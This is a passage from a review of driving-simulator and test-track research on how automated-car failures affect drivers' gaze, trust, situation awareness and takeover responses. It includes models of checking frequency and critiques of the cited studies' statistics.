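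The most likely explanation is that the researchers used everyone who had usable data for each measure. People can rate their awareness on a phone when the eye-tracker has failed, so more of them would have usable ratings than usable gaze recordings. The size of the prediction model's dataset also supports this explanation. It had 1,634 samples, equivalent to about 27 participants with complete data, whereas 44 people giving about 30 ratings in each of two drives would have supplied about 2,640.

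The mismatch does not make the results wrong, but if 58 people supplied the ratings and 25 supplied the gaze data, comparing the averages cannot show that the participants who looked ahead more also felt more aware. Twenty-five people is also a small sample for estimating the size of the gaze effects.

### Did looking ahead go with awareness?

The prediction model is a more direct test, because it links ratings to gaze in the same people at about the same time. Avetisyan and colleagues trained the model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to estimate each awareness rating from gaze, heart rate, skin conductance and personal details such as age. They then used SHAP, a technique that divides each prediction among the inputs, to see how much each input had raised or lowered the predicted rating.

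In the model, more fixations on the game went with higher predicted awareness (a rank correlation of 0.724), and more fixations on the centre screen went with lower predicted awareness (−0.302). This is the opposite of what would be expected if errors raised awareness by drawing drivers' eyes from the game to the road. Avetisyan and colleagues call these findings "somewhat counterintuitive" and suggest that the timing or duration of fixations may have influenced them.

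Differences between people could produce this pattern. Participants who feel they understand the situation may be more willing to play Tetris, while those who feel lost may watch the road more. Errors could then make everyone look at the road more and rate themselves higher, even though the people who looked at the road most rated themselves lowest. This would reconcile the two findings, but gaze could no longer explain the ratings.

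The model's most important inputs support this reading. The participant's age and knowledge of automated cars mattered more than any eye-tracking measure. People who knew more about automated cars had lower predicted awareness, and women had higher predicted awareness than men. If the researchers tested the model on people whose ratings were also in its training data, it could also have learned who tends to give high ratings, which would inflate its measured accuracy. Its predictions correlated 0.78 with the ratings, and its average error was 0.71 points on a scale of only three points.

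Self-ratings can also reflect how an event turned out. A driver who has just spotted a pedestrian that the car missed may rate their awareness a 3 at the next prompt for that reason alone, and the drive without errors has no such events to raise ratings. Avetisyan and colleagues acknowledge that a single self-reported item may not fully capture awareness, and they recommend objective measures for future work.

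Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021), in *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, analysed data from 32 people who each watched 33 videos, each 1 to 20 seconds long, showing traffic from the driver's seat of a Level 3 car. After each video, the participants rebuilt the scene by placing the other cars around their own and judging whether each was faster or slower. Their score, from 0 to 1, depended on how many cars they placed, how accurately they placed them and whether they got the speeds right.

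In the model for these data, more fixations on the rear-view mirror were associated with higher awareness, and more fixations on the road with lower awareness. Zhou and colleagues think this is because a driver who keeps looking ahead has less time for the mirrors. The participants did not play a game, deal with automation errors or control a car, so the result provides little evidence about failures. But it did not rely on self-ratings, and like the Michigan ratings, it suggests that looking ahead more need not mean greater awareness.

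Louw and Merat, by contrast, concluded from their fog experiment that scenarios which draw drivers' gaze towards the road centre are more likely to increase awareness. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the different tasks. Their drivers had to work out what the car directly in front was doing, whereas the people in the video study had to account for traffic on all sides, including behind them.

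Drivers may also look at the road more because they know less. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) varied how much information the car gave drivers about the situation. Drivers looked at the road 18 percent of the time without this information and about 12 percent of the time with it, and they trusted the car more when they had it. Those without it were presumably looking for what the car had not told them. A driver who watches the road closely after an error could likewise be well motivated but still short of information.

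### What participants expected

Before the drives, Avetisyan and colleagues told participants that the car could fail to detect an obstacle or issue an unnecessary request. Such a warning can reduce the effect of an error. In *The more you know* (2019), a study of trust in highly automated driving, takeovers and malfunctions temporarily lowered drivers' trust, which recovered as they drove on without errors. Clear information beforehand prevented this drop.

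Even so, trust differed between the two kinds of drive in the Michigan experiment (F(1,62) = 13.7, p < 0.001), presumably because participants trusted the car less after it had made errors. People who buy a car and have never thought about missed hazards might react more strongly. However, participants in the experiment heard a briefing that stressed vigilance and got phone prompts about their awareness twice a minute, so those who then met an error may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The same prompts ran in both drives, so they cannot explain the difference on their own, but they could have amplified it.

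### What an average over a drive can hide

The comparison between drives also cannot show how long any effect lasted. Suppose each of the two errors raised a participant's rating by one point for one minute and then had no further effect. The average over 15 minutes would rise by 2/15, or about 0.13 of a point. The average would rise by the same amount if the errors had instead made the driver slightly more vigilant for the whole drive.

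The gaze averages also include the seconds in which participants were dealing with the missed hazard, when almost anyone would look at the road and stop playing Tetris. Some of the difference between the drives could therefore come from participants' response to the hazard rather than from a change in monitoring afterwards. Both drives began and ended with a correct request, so comparing gaze just before the last request in each would show whether participants who had met two errors were still watching more closely several minutes later.

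### The earlier experiments cited in support

Avetisyan and colleagues cite two earlier simulator experiments as evidence that errors and system limits trigger compensatory behaviour and better awareness. In one, forty people took a 17-minute motorway drive in a Level 3 car after receiving information designed either to raise or to lower their trust in it. The high-trust group looked less at the road and the instrument cluster and more at their non-driving task. When a collision threatened, they took over more than a second later on average, and six of them crashed, compared with none in the low-trust group.

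These results are striking, but they concern what people had heard before the drive. The researchers gave the two groups different introductions and the same three situations. They measured trust, reliance and takeover performance, but not awareness. The introductions are more like the videos that Avetisyan and colleagues showed to their high-risk and low-risk groups than like the false alarm and the miss.

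The other experiment did vary the automation. *The effect of reliability on drivers' trust and behavior in conditional automation* (Schwarz, Gaspar and Brown, 2019) reports on 20 people who each drove twice, with cars of different abilities. An earlier report by Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (2016), gives the fullest data. Their 2017 conference paper of the same title describes the same 20 drivers, simulator and events, so the three publications count as one piece of evidence.

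The drivers sat in a real car inside a moving dome at the University of Iowa and answered trivia questions on an iPad while the automation was on. The researchers promised them a $15 bonus for a high score but paid it to everyone. Each drive lasted about 30 minutes. The more capable car handled a construction zone, missing lane lines and a sharp curve by itself, while the less capable car requested a takeover for each. Some other events differed less between the drives or not at all. The table lists the notice drivers received and how much of their gaze was on the road centre while the automation was on.

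| Event | Request from more capable car | Request from less capable car | Gaze on road centre, more capable | Gaze on road centre, less capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | None | 10 s before | 35% | 40% |
| Missing lane lines | None | 10 s before | 23% | 38% |
| Sharp curve | None | 10 s before | 20% | 40% |
| Slow vehicle ahead | 10 s before | 5 s before | 35% | 30% |
| Motorway exit | 30 s before | 30 s before | 48% | 55% |
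| Car ahead slows briefly (three events) | None | None | 19% | 18% |

The gaze figures in the table are approximate because they average means for four age and sex groups, which Schwarz and colleagues report to the nearest ten percentage points. Differences of five points mean little, and the researchers did not test the group means for significance.

Drivers looked at the road more where the less capable car asked them to take over and the other car did not. This is expected, since a takeover request prompts the driver to look up. The calculation may also exaggerate the difference. Schwarz and colleagues computed gaze over a running window of 17 seconds, so the values for the first moments after a driver switched the automation back on would still include looks from manual driving.

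The three events in which the car ahead slowed briefly are more informative about general alertness, because both cars handled them without help. During these events, drivers looked at the road no more in the less capable car than in the more capable one, and they looked at it little in both. The motorway exit came last in both drives, with the same notice, and drivers looked at the road somewhat more in the less capable car. That difference could be a lasting effect of the earlier requests or noise in a sample of 20.

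The less capable car was also unreliable in a different way from the Michigan one. It always issued a request when it could not cope, so its drivers never experienced a miss or a silent failure. Schwarz and colleagues did not try to measure situation awareness, which they considered difficult to define, let alone measure. As a rough guide to trust, they asked drivers 18 times how comfortable they felt, and again after each drive. They had expected the requests to damage trust, but neither the car's ability nor the order of the drives significantly affected the post-drive comfort ratings.

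The 2019 article also reports that what drivers learned in their first drive affected their behavior in the second. This effect was stronger among drivers over 25, and strongest among the women in that group. Dividing 20 people by age, sex and order leaves only two or three in each cell, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Still, it is plausible that the first drive affected the second, and this matters for the Michigan comparison. About half of those participants had already experienced a false alarm and a miss before they began the drive without errors. If they were still wary during that drive, the difference between the two drives understates the effect of the errors.

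## Why a failure changes where drivers look

A driver who watches the road more closely after an error may have learned something about the car, or may simply have had a fright. The effects of learning and fright would probably fade at different speeds, and different events would bring them back. At least four changes in the driver could be at work after the drift at the roadworks:

- The driver may expect further failures because one has just happened.
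- The driver may trust the car less, and be unwilling to leave anything to it, including tasks that have nothing to do with keeping its lane.
- The driver may see more risk. Another drift may seem no more likely than before, but the lorry has made it obvious what one could cost.
- The driver may be physically aroused. A racing heart and a rush of alertness follow most scares, and they tend to narrow attention to whatever looks threatening.

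A serious failure probably causes all four at once, which makes them hard to separate. But they lead to different predictions about gaze.

| Cause | Where the extra looks should go | What should strengthen the effect | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting more failures | Where that kind of failure shows, such as the lane edges after a drift | More failures, especially of a kind the driver did not know about | Until the driver has had enough trouble-free driving |
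| Lower trust | Everything the automation handles, and away from non-driving tasks | Errors that make the car seem incompetent in general | Until trust recovers |
| Higher perceived risk | Where harm could come from, such as the lorry | Severe near misses, but also fog or heavy traffic without any failure | While the situation still seems dangerous |
| Bodily arousal | The threat, with less scanning elsewhere | Anything startling, including another driver's horn | Minutes, until the body calms down |

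### What makes a place worth a look

The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed a widely used account of where people look, called SEEV after its four ingredients: salience, effort, expectancy and value. One common form adds them up:

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is how strongly an area A attracts a look. S is how conspicuous the area is, and EF is the effort of moving the eyes and head there. EX (expectancy) is how often something new happens there, and V (value) is how much it would matter to miss it. The lowercase letters are weights that set how much each term counts. Some versions multiply expectancy by value, since an area where a lot happens but none of it matters is hardly worth looking at.

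A failure can change every term in SEEV. A flashing symbol makes the dashboard more salient, and putting the phone away reduces the effort of looking at the road. The drift raises the expectancy for the lane edges, and the lorry raises the value of watching that side. SEEV has no term for trust, so trust would have to work through the other terms, mostly by making failures seem more likely. Arousal would probably change the weights, giving more weight to salience.

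*Modeling drivers visual attention allocation while interacting vehicle technologies* reports two experiments that tested the SEEV model with simulated traffic and in-car tasks. Giving a task higher priority had a significant effect on where people looked. When the flow of information increased, people looked more at in-car tasks, which need the sharp centre of vision, but they did not look more for lane keeping, which peripheral vision can support. A driver who expects another drift may therefore guard against it without moving their eyes, and an eye-tracker would not record any change.

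The terms also apply to people who are only supervising. Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter (2022), in *What Attracts the Driver’s Eye?*, showed 20 students two-minute videos of a motorway drive and asked them to act as if they were monitoring a self-driving car. The students looked most at the left mirror just before the car moved left or while a vehicle was visible in that mirror, and at the right mirror just before the car moved back after overtaking. When told to watch for the car crossing 100 km/h, or for vehicles alongside, they shifted their gaze to suit the task. Eisma and colleagues conclude that supervisors look mainly where they expect to find something valuable.

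The experiment included no failures, so it supports the general account but not its application to automation errors. The students also looked at the speedometer most when the road was nearly empty and little was happening. A glance at the dashboard can therefore mean that a driver has attention to spare rather than that they are suspicious.

### How often to check: an illustration

Effort, expectancy and value can go into a simple calculation of how often a driver should check the automation. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

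Suppose the driver checks f times an hour at even intervals, and each check costs c, for instance by interrupting a video. Failures come at random at a rate of λ an hour, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs L. On average, a failure begins halfway between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for 1/(2f) hours. The total cost per hour is

cost = c·f + λL/(2f)

More checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, c − λL/(2f²), equals zero, which gives the best checking rate:

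f* = √(λL/2c)

If the failure rate λ doubles, the driver should check √2 times as often, or about 41 percent more. The failure rate would have to be four times as high to justify checking twice as often.

If a driver expects two failures every three hours, and a one-second delay in noticing a failure is as bad as making 48 checks, the best rate is 240 checks an hour, or one every 15 seconds. If the expected failure rate doubles, the best interval falls to 10.6 seconds.

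The formula multiplies L by λ, so doubling the loss from delay has the same effect as doubling the failure rate. A researcher who counts checks after a near miss with a lorry therefore cannot tell whether the driver thinks another drift is more likely or thinks it would be worse. Halving c, the burden of each check, also has the same effect, and a driver who has just put the phone away has done something similar.

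The formula treats every second of delay as equally harmful, although a drift may do no harm for two seconds and then cause a crash in the third. It also assumes that the driver notices the failure at the next check, but people can look straight at a hazard without noticing it.

### Learning the failure rate

Drivers do not know λ and have to estimate it from experience. A standard statistical model (a gamma prior on the rate of a Poisson process) gives the driver a starting belief that is worth having seen *a* failures in *b* hours. After T quiet hours, the expected rate is a/(b + T). If k failures then happen in quick succession, it jumps to (a + k)/(b + T). Each further quiet hour adds one to the bottom of the fraction and brings the rate down again. The quiet time x needed to return to the earlier rate satisfies

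(a + k)/(b + T + x) = a/(b + T)

so x = k(b + T)/a.

A driver with a = 1 and b = 1 hour drives for half an hour without trouble and then meets two failures. The expected failure rate returns to its level just before the failures after 2 × 1.5 / 1 = 3 hours without another failure. The following illustration uses this driver's expected rates in the checking formula, with the same costs as before.

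| Moment | Expected failures per hour | Time between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the failures | 0.67 | 15.0 s |
| Just after them | 2.00 | 8.7 s |
| 10 quiet minutes later | 1.80 | 9.1 s |
| 1 quiet hour later | 1.20 | 11.2 s |
| 3 quiet hours later | 0.67 | 15.0 s |

Researchers have measured a far quicker return than this. That is evidence against a steadily learned expectation being the main cause of the extra looking, since ten minutes without another failure should barely have weakened the expectation. Arousal fits a quick return best. Perceived risk also fits if it depends on the scene and falls once the lorry is out of sight. Lower trust fits only if trust recovers about as fast, which it may, since drivers in *The more you know* regained theirs during the same drive.

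Expectation could still play a part if drivers learn differently from the model. A driver who blames the roadworks for the drift has no reason to expect another once the lane markings are clear again, so the rate of drifts they expect could drop immediately. Also, few experimental drives last three hours, so a small remaining effect could easily go unnoticed.

The effect of a failure depends on how firmly a driver holds the starting belief. A driver with a = 10 and b = 10 hours also begins by expecting one failure an hour but holds that view more firmly. The same two failures would then raise the expected rate by only a fifth, and checking by about 10 percent instead of 73 percent. This may be why, in *The more you know*, clear information beforehand prevented the loss of trust, because drivers learned little from an error they already knew about.

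### What people do with unreliable machines

An early laboratory study suggests that people respond to changes in automation's reliability as well as to its average level. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

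In a study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people using automation of constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than people using automation whose reliability varied. The usual interpretation is that people watch automation more closely when its reliability varies. This is an inference, because the study measured what people detected, not where they looked. If it is right, it helps explain why a failure after a long faultless spell might make a driver more attentive. But the varying reliability changed every ten minutes, so a single failure may not have the same effect.

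When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. In the checking formula, a person with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by checking, so even a low expected failure rate justifies constant watching. Having no other task may protect drivers less. The Level 2 drivers in Chouchane and colleagues' simulator had no other task either, yet those who supervised for longer reacted more slowly. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

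A later experiment is harder to explain by expectancy, because seeing more errors on one display did not lead people to look at it more. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. The worst display erred six times as often as the best, so by the square-root rule it should have received √6, or about 2.4, times as many checks. Eye-tracking showed that people spread their attention roughly equally over all three, and they were about as good at detecting failures on each. They may never have worked out which display was worst, or they may have settled into checking the displays in a regular cycle.

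The same people failed to notice the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they detected errors less well under a heavier workload. Errors that people don't notice cannot raise their expectation of errors, so the effective λ for a driver depends on the kind of error and how busy the driver is, as well as on the car.

### The loop between trust and reliance

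Trust and reliance affect each other over time, in what Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) describe in *Trust in automated vehicles* as a feedback cycle. Drivers come to a new car with expectations shaped by the media, other people and their own dispositions. These expectations set their initial trust, which influences how far they rely on the automation in a given situation. They then see how the car behaves, judge whether relying on it was appropriate, and revise their mental model of what the car can do. The revised model sets their trust for the next situation.

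A failure reverses the loop, so the driver trusts the car less, relies on it less and watches it more. The car will then usually drive well, and a driver who is watching will see that, regain trust and look away again. If the loop works this way, the extra monitoring causes its own decline. That decline may be faster than the time without failures alone would suggest, because an attentive driver collects more evidence per minute.

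Drivers can also fail to update their trust in the automation. Walker and colleagues point out that non-driving tasks may keep drivers from observing what the system does. A driver absorbed in a phone may miss a series of small lane wobbles and keep trusting the car until something dramatic happens. A driver who stops using the automation after one failure would also get no evidence that could restore trust.

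Walker and colleagues illustrate normal learning with an on-road study in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control for the first time. The participants read the relevant part of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limits that drivers have read about but never encounter tend to drop out of their mental model of the system, so a later failure can surprise someone who once knew it could happen.

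For the same reason, Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the different situations a driver has encountered, not by hours or kilometres. This is a good objection to the learning model above, where every quiet hour counts the same in T. Three hours on a clearly marked motorway give a driver hardly any information about roadworks. A driver who understood this would need to see the automation handle new roadworks well before relaxing about them, but might relax about everything else almost immediately.

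### How closely gaze follows trust

If lower trust explains the extra looking, drivers who trust the car less should monitor it more. The best evidence comes from Hergeth and colleagues, who compared drivers' trust ratings with how often they looked up to monitor the automation. Walker and colleagues describe the relationship they found between trust and monitoring as strong. A later study by Walker and others related glances to skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal. The simulator experiments that varied how drivers were introduced to the car, or how much the car explained, also support a link between lower trust and more monitoring.

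However, an explanation from the car may reduce the need to look as well as raise trust, and people who trust a car may look away for reasons other than trust. Walker and colleagues stress that trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload and time pressure also matter.

Several studies have found that drivers' reported trust does not always match their behaviour. In the Iowa simulator, the less capable car's extra takeover requests made drivers look at the road more but did not make them less comfortable with the car afterwards. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) put 25 drivers through eight near misses in a simulated Level 2 or Level 3 car. Drivers' trust ratings fell as they approached and passed the point of the projected collision, and were lower in the Level 2 condition. The researchers also coded where drivers had their hands around the time of the collision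 alert, and concluded that hand position did not agree with the ratings. Hand position differs from gaze, but drivers change both when they are less willing to rely on the car, so the result suggests that neither should be treated as a direct measure of trust.

Researchers also infer drivers' reliance on automation from how much they work on another task. In the simulator study *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), 26 students tapped targets on a tablet until the car issued a takeover request, which happened four times. Trust and tapping rate were positively correlated (r = 0.431), so trust would account for about 19 percent of the variation in tapping. Trust did not predict how quickly the students took over.

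Even the 19 percent is probably too high. The researchers report p < 0.001 for the correlation, but with 26 independent people it would be closer to 0.03, so they appear to have counted each person's four drives as separate observations. Everyone also did the drives in the same order, and trust and tapping both rose between the first request and the third, so practice at tapping could have produced some of the correlation. The researchers had told participants to maximise their performance on the tapping task, which left less room for trust to affect how much attention they gave it.

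Trust seems to be one of several influences on where drivers look. It predicts how a driver will divide attention over a long automated stretch better than it predicts what the driver will do just after a failure, when the car's alerts and the traffic also strongly attract gaze.

### False alarms and misses

The causes also differ in which errors should change drivers' monitoring most. A miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually causes a needless stop. If drivers respond mainly to the number of errors, misses and false alarms should have similar effects, but if they respond to risk, misses should have a larger effect.

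Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, compared false alarms and misses with 30 people in a driving simulator in Munich. In each of 16 trials, the car drove for about a minute along a foggy urban road while the participant played a word game. Near a junction, a screen showed what the car had detected and suggested braking or going straight on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. In "false alarm events" the junction was empty, but the car might report an obstacle and suggest braking. In "miss events" a pedestrian was about to cross, but the car might report nothing and suggest going straight on. The suggestions were right in 100, 75 or 50 percent of trials, depending on the group.

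On five-point scales, participants trusted the car slightly more in false alarm events than in miss events (3.57 against 3.46) and rated their own situation awareness lower (2.79 against 3.25). Li and colleagues think perceived risk explains the difference in trust, and several participants said in interviews that hitting a pedestrian seemed too severe a consequence. The statistics for the trust result contain an error, because the printed F value, 2.844, does not fit the reported p < 0.05. The same F value is also printed for the effect of wording, where p is 0.092.

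A bigger difficulty is that much of the gap is unrelated to errors. The car never made a mistake in the 100 percent group, yet these participants still rated their awareness about 0.36 points higher in "miss events", where the pedestrian was present. The gap was about 0.5 points in the two groups that experienced errors, so the misses themselves can explain at most roughly 0.15 points. The rest probably comes from the pedestrian's presence. This is more likely because the awareness score included items about how complex and changeable the situation was, and a junction with a pedestrian is more complex than an empty one. The trust gap was also nearly the same, on average, in the groups that experienced errors (0.11 points) and the group that did not (0.09 points).

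The comparison between groups is more useful. Participants with less reliable cars trusted them less (4.05, 3.40 and 3.09 from the most to the least reliable) and rated their own awareness higher (2.74, 3.05 and 3.26). One participant with the perfect car said she had virtually stopped observing the road by the last few trials. Either expectation or trust could explain this. But Li and colleagues began each trial with a message about how likely the car was to succeed, and between trials they told participants that the next car came from a different supplier. The results therefore show how people react to a car when told how reliable it is, not how a driver learns from one car's mistakes. The study also did not record gaze.

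A small result in *From Overtrust to Distrust* also hints at a role for risk. Trust rose over the first three takeover requests, for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks and a motorway exit, and dipped slightly after the fourth, for a pedestrian crossing illegally. The researchers suggest that danger to a person carries more emotional weight, even when the car performs just as well. But the dip was not statistically significant, and the pedestrian always came last, so fatigue or chance could also explain it. The earlier rise suggests that a car can build trust by announcing a limit in good time.

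### Announced and silent faults

In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) tested what drivers do when a fault doesn't affect how the car drives. Thirty-seven people completed three 12-minute drives in a moving simulator in Coventry, working on a paper word search while a Level 3 car drove. In one drive, the turn signals failed to appear on the car's displays while it was overtaking, with no warning. In another, a ransom message appeared on the touchscreen as the car began to overtake, addressing the driver by name and demanding £200 in Bitcoin. The third drive had no fault. The car didn't ask anyone to take over in any of the drives.

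Nobody took over in the drive without a fault. Six people did after the silent fault and nine after the ransom message, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was clearer for the word search, which 32 people resumed after the silent fault and 24 after the message (p = 0.017). People who took over gave lower trust ratings than those who did not, but average ratings on the situational trust scale did not differ between the three drives.

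The silent fault probably taught drivers very little, because only one of the six who took over afterwards reported noticing that the turn signals were missing. The others may have taken over because they were uneasy about the traffic. Explanations that rely on expectation are weak when drivers miss failures, because a car can fail repeatedly without changing its driver's estimate of λ if the driver is looking at a word search.

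The ransom message is harder to interpret. Payre and colleagues treat the drop in word searching as a sign of lower trust, and propose measuring how much people engage in a non-driving task instead of asking them how much they trust the car. But the message also gave people something else to do, since they could read it and dismiss it with a button, and some seem to have attended to the screen instead of taking over. The 73 percent of drivers who let the car go on driving apparently distinguished a hacked screen from faulty steering, as someone reasoning about the failure rate would.

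One driver took over and crashed about four seconds after the message appeared. The message gave no evidence that the car would drive badly, so alarm explains what the driver did better than an expectation of driving failure does.

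## Whether closer watching makes drivers readier to intervene

After the drift at the roadworks, the driver in the example puts the phone away and watches the road. To prevent a crash at the next failure, the driver also needs to have hands on or near the wheel, realise that the car will not deal with the problem, and steer or brake early enough and by the right amount. Some drivers in experiments have managed only part of this, so closer monitoring after a failure does not necessarily improve a driver's response to the next one.

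### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers had to supervise highly reliable automation. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyzes video of 76 of these drivers and gives the fullest account of what happened.

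The drivers sat in a Volvo that followed another Volvo at up to 70 km/h on a test track near Gothenburg, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The experimenters told them to supervise continuously and gave examples of things the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 had classroom training on this. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder.

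After 30 minutes without trouble, the car came over a crest and a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, appeared about 11 seconds ahead. The lead vehicle soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the following car was about three seconds from the object. The automation did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. All but one driver kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

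Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help either. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold it and were reminded if they let go for more than five seconds, nine crashed (30 percent), compared with 12 of the 46 who could take their hands off (26 percent). In the experiment that compared the two rules directly, drivers who had to hold the wheel started steering a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, and the others 1.58 seconds before. That difference could easily be due to chance.

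Holding the wheel probably matters more when the car steers wrongly. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator study in which 32 people drove a Level 2 car that reached its limit in a bend. Every driver ended up in the oncoming lane. The researchers measured steering reaction times of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds and identified a new part of the reaction time, the "hands-on time" that drivers need to get hold of the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment by Llaneras and others in which drivers handled a silent lane drift better if the car made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look up. A driver holding the wheel may feel a drift and can correct it at once, but can't feel a garbage bag on the road ahead.

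Drivers' attention during the half hour before the event was related to whether they crashed. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined the whole drive for 54 of the participants. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked little at the road ahead, were slow to look up after a reminder, or kept their gaze unusually concentrated on the road centre. A fixed stare may be a sign of a wandering mind, in which case it would not cause the crash. Looking ahead more was the main change that Avetisyan and colleagues found in drives with errors, but a driver who reacts to a scare by staring straight ahead is not obviously safer.

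Looking away is still dangerous. In simulators, drivers absorbed in their phones when a hazard appears sometimes look up too late to take control.

### Waiting for the car to act

Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers who crashed saw the object but expected the car to act, and did not understand that they had to act themselves.

After the event, Pipkorn and colleagues sorted drivers by how far they said they had trusted the automation to handle it. The 46 high-trust drivers first showed surprise, for instance by craning their necks, a median of 7.57 seconds before reaching the object, and the 26 low-trust drivers 7.34 seconds before. Both groups had therefore noticed something odd at about the same time. But the high-trust drivers started steering 1.10 seconds before the object and the low-trust drivers 1.91 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. All 21 drivers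 who crashed were in the high-trust group. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none braked.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver's brain continuously predicts how quickly the object ahead should grow in view, and prompts action when it grows faster than predicted. A driver who expects the car to brake lets the object get larger before acting. The idea also explains why drivers reacted with surprise about two seconds earlier to the inflatable car than to the garbage bag, since a larger object grows faster in view.

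One weakness in the evidence for expectation is that the researchers asked drivers about it afterwards. Someone who has just driven into a garbage bag has good reason to say that the car should have stopped. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the link between trust and crashing is an association. Expecting the car to act also separated the two groups less clearly than the trust ratings suggest. Among drivers who crashed, 95 percent said they had expected it to act, but 74 percent of those who avoided the object said they had either expected it or been unsure.

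The drivers had heard that the car might not respond to objects in its lane, but half an hour of faultless driving seems to have outweighed the warning. A real failure might be more convincing. Having seen the car ignore one object could help a driver more at the next obstacle than extra glances would.

Drivers can be slow to intervene even when they know the car will not act. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, told 48 drivers that their simulated car could not detect or respond to any hazard. Each made four trips along a 30 mph urban road, two of them with automation, and met pedestrians and oncoming cars that might cross their path. Most people reacted before a possible hazard became a real one when driving manually, but tended to wait until it had become real when automation was on.

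The instructions may have encouraged the delay. Lee and colleagues asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible and to switch it back on quickly after taking over. A manual driver who is unsure about a pedestrian can ease off the accelerator without giving anything up, but these drivers had to end the automation to do anything. Owners of cars with automation face a milder version of this choice, because they would have to switch off a feature they paid for.

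Drivers can also know what to do and still fail to do it. In the study that tested the bend, the car also braked hard for no reason. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 participants failed to do so, although 16 had received the sort of information found in a car's manual.

### How fast a watchful driver reacts

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested drivers under highly favourable conditions. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds sat in a fixed simulator with their hands resting on the wheel and nothing to look at but the road. Each of 192 trials lasted 15 seconds. The car entered a bend at about 18 mph, and a few seconds later its steering went slightly or badly wrong without any signal. The driver took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In half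 the trials, the driver also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button at certain ones and kept count of them, a task that occupied the mind but left the eyes free.

The researchers graded each failure by F, the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened. They then measured T, how much of that time remained when the driver took over. On average, without the letter task,

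T = 0.33 + 0.36·F

and the reaction time is F − T. Drivers who always reacted equally fast would have had a slope of 1, while drivers who always waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge would have had a slope of 0. The actual slope lies between the two. A separate equation predicts how far a typical driver turned the wheel in the first correction, about 35.7 × T^(−0.85) degrees. The table gives the results of these equations for the four failures that the researchers repeated most.

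| Time to road edge at failure (F) | Reaction time | Time left at takeover (T) | Time left with letter task | Largest wheel turn, no letter task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 s | 1.10 s | 1.13 s | 1.01 s | 32° |
| 4.68 s | 2.67 s | 2.01 s | 1.87 s | 20° |
| 7.12 s | 4.23 s | 2.89 s | 2.72 s | 14° |
| 9.55 s | 5.78 s | 3.77 s | 3.57 s | 12° |

These drivers took over four seconds to act on a gentle drift, even though they were watching. Mole and colleagues think people add up small errors over time until there is enough evidence to respond. If so, closer watching can shorten the delay only up to a point, because the errors from a slow drift take time to add up.

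The letter task reduced drivers' margin by about a tenth of a second and made their responses more variable. With the same time left, they also turned the wheel about 12 percent less, though the true figure could be from 3 to 20 percent. A driver who watches the road while thinking about a recent near miss might be similarly affected, although none of the drivers in this experiment had just had a fright.

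Whenever drivers in the experiment intervened, they took over before the car left the road, and they ran off the road afterwards on only nine occasions. Differences between trials by the same driver made up about 61 percent of the spread in T, and differences between drivers about 35 percent. A quick response to one failure is therefore a weak guide to how the same driver will respond to another.

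### Whether one failure helps with the next

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* concludes that takeover times shorten as drivers gain experience with automation. Mole and colleagues cite an analysis of many experiments in which drivers facing their first takeover request were about a second slower than drivers who had faced one before. When they add that second to their own model, the car leaves its lane in more than three-quarters of the simulated failures on typical rural and motorway bends. Practising takeovers or reading about them beforehand also helps most with the first real one, since by the second every driver has had some practice.

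Crashes can fall steeply from one event to the next, as they did between the two hard-braking events in the fog-and-screen experiment by Louw and colleagues. This improvement does not necessarily come from closer watching. In their silent-failure experiment, drivers took over sooner with repetition, although their gaze changed little.

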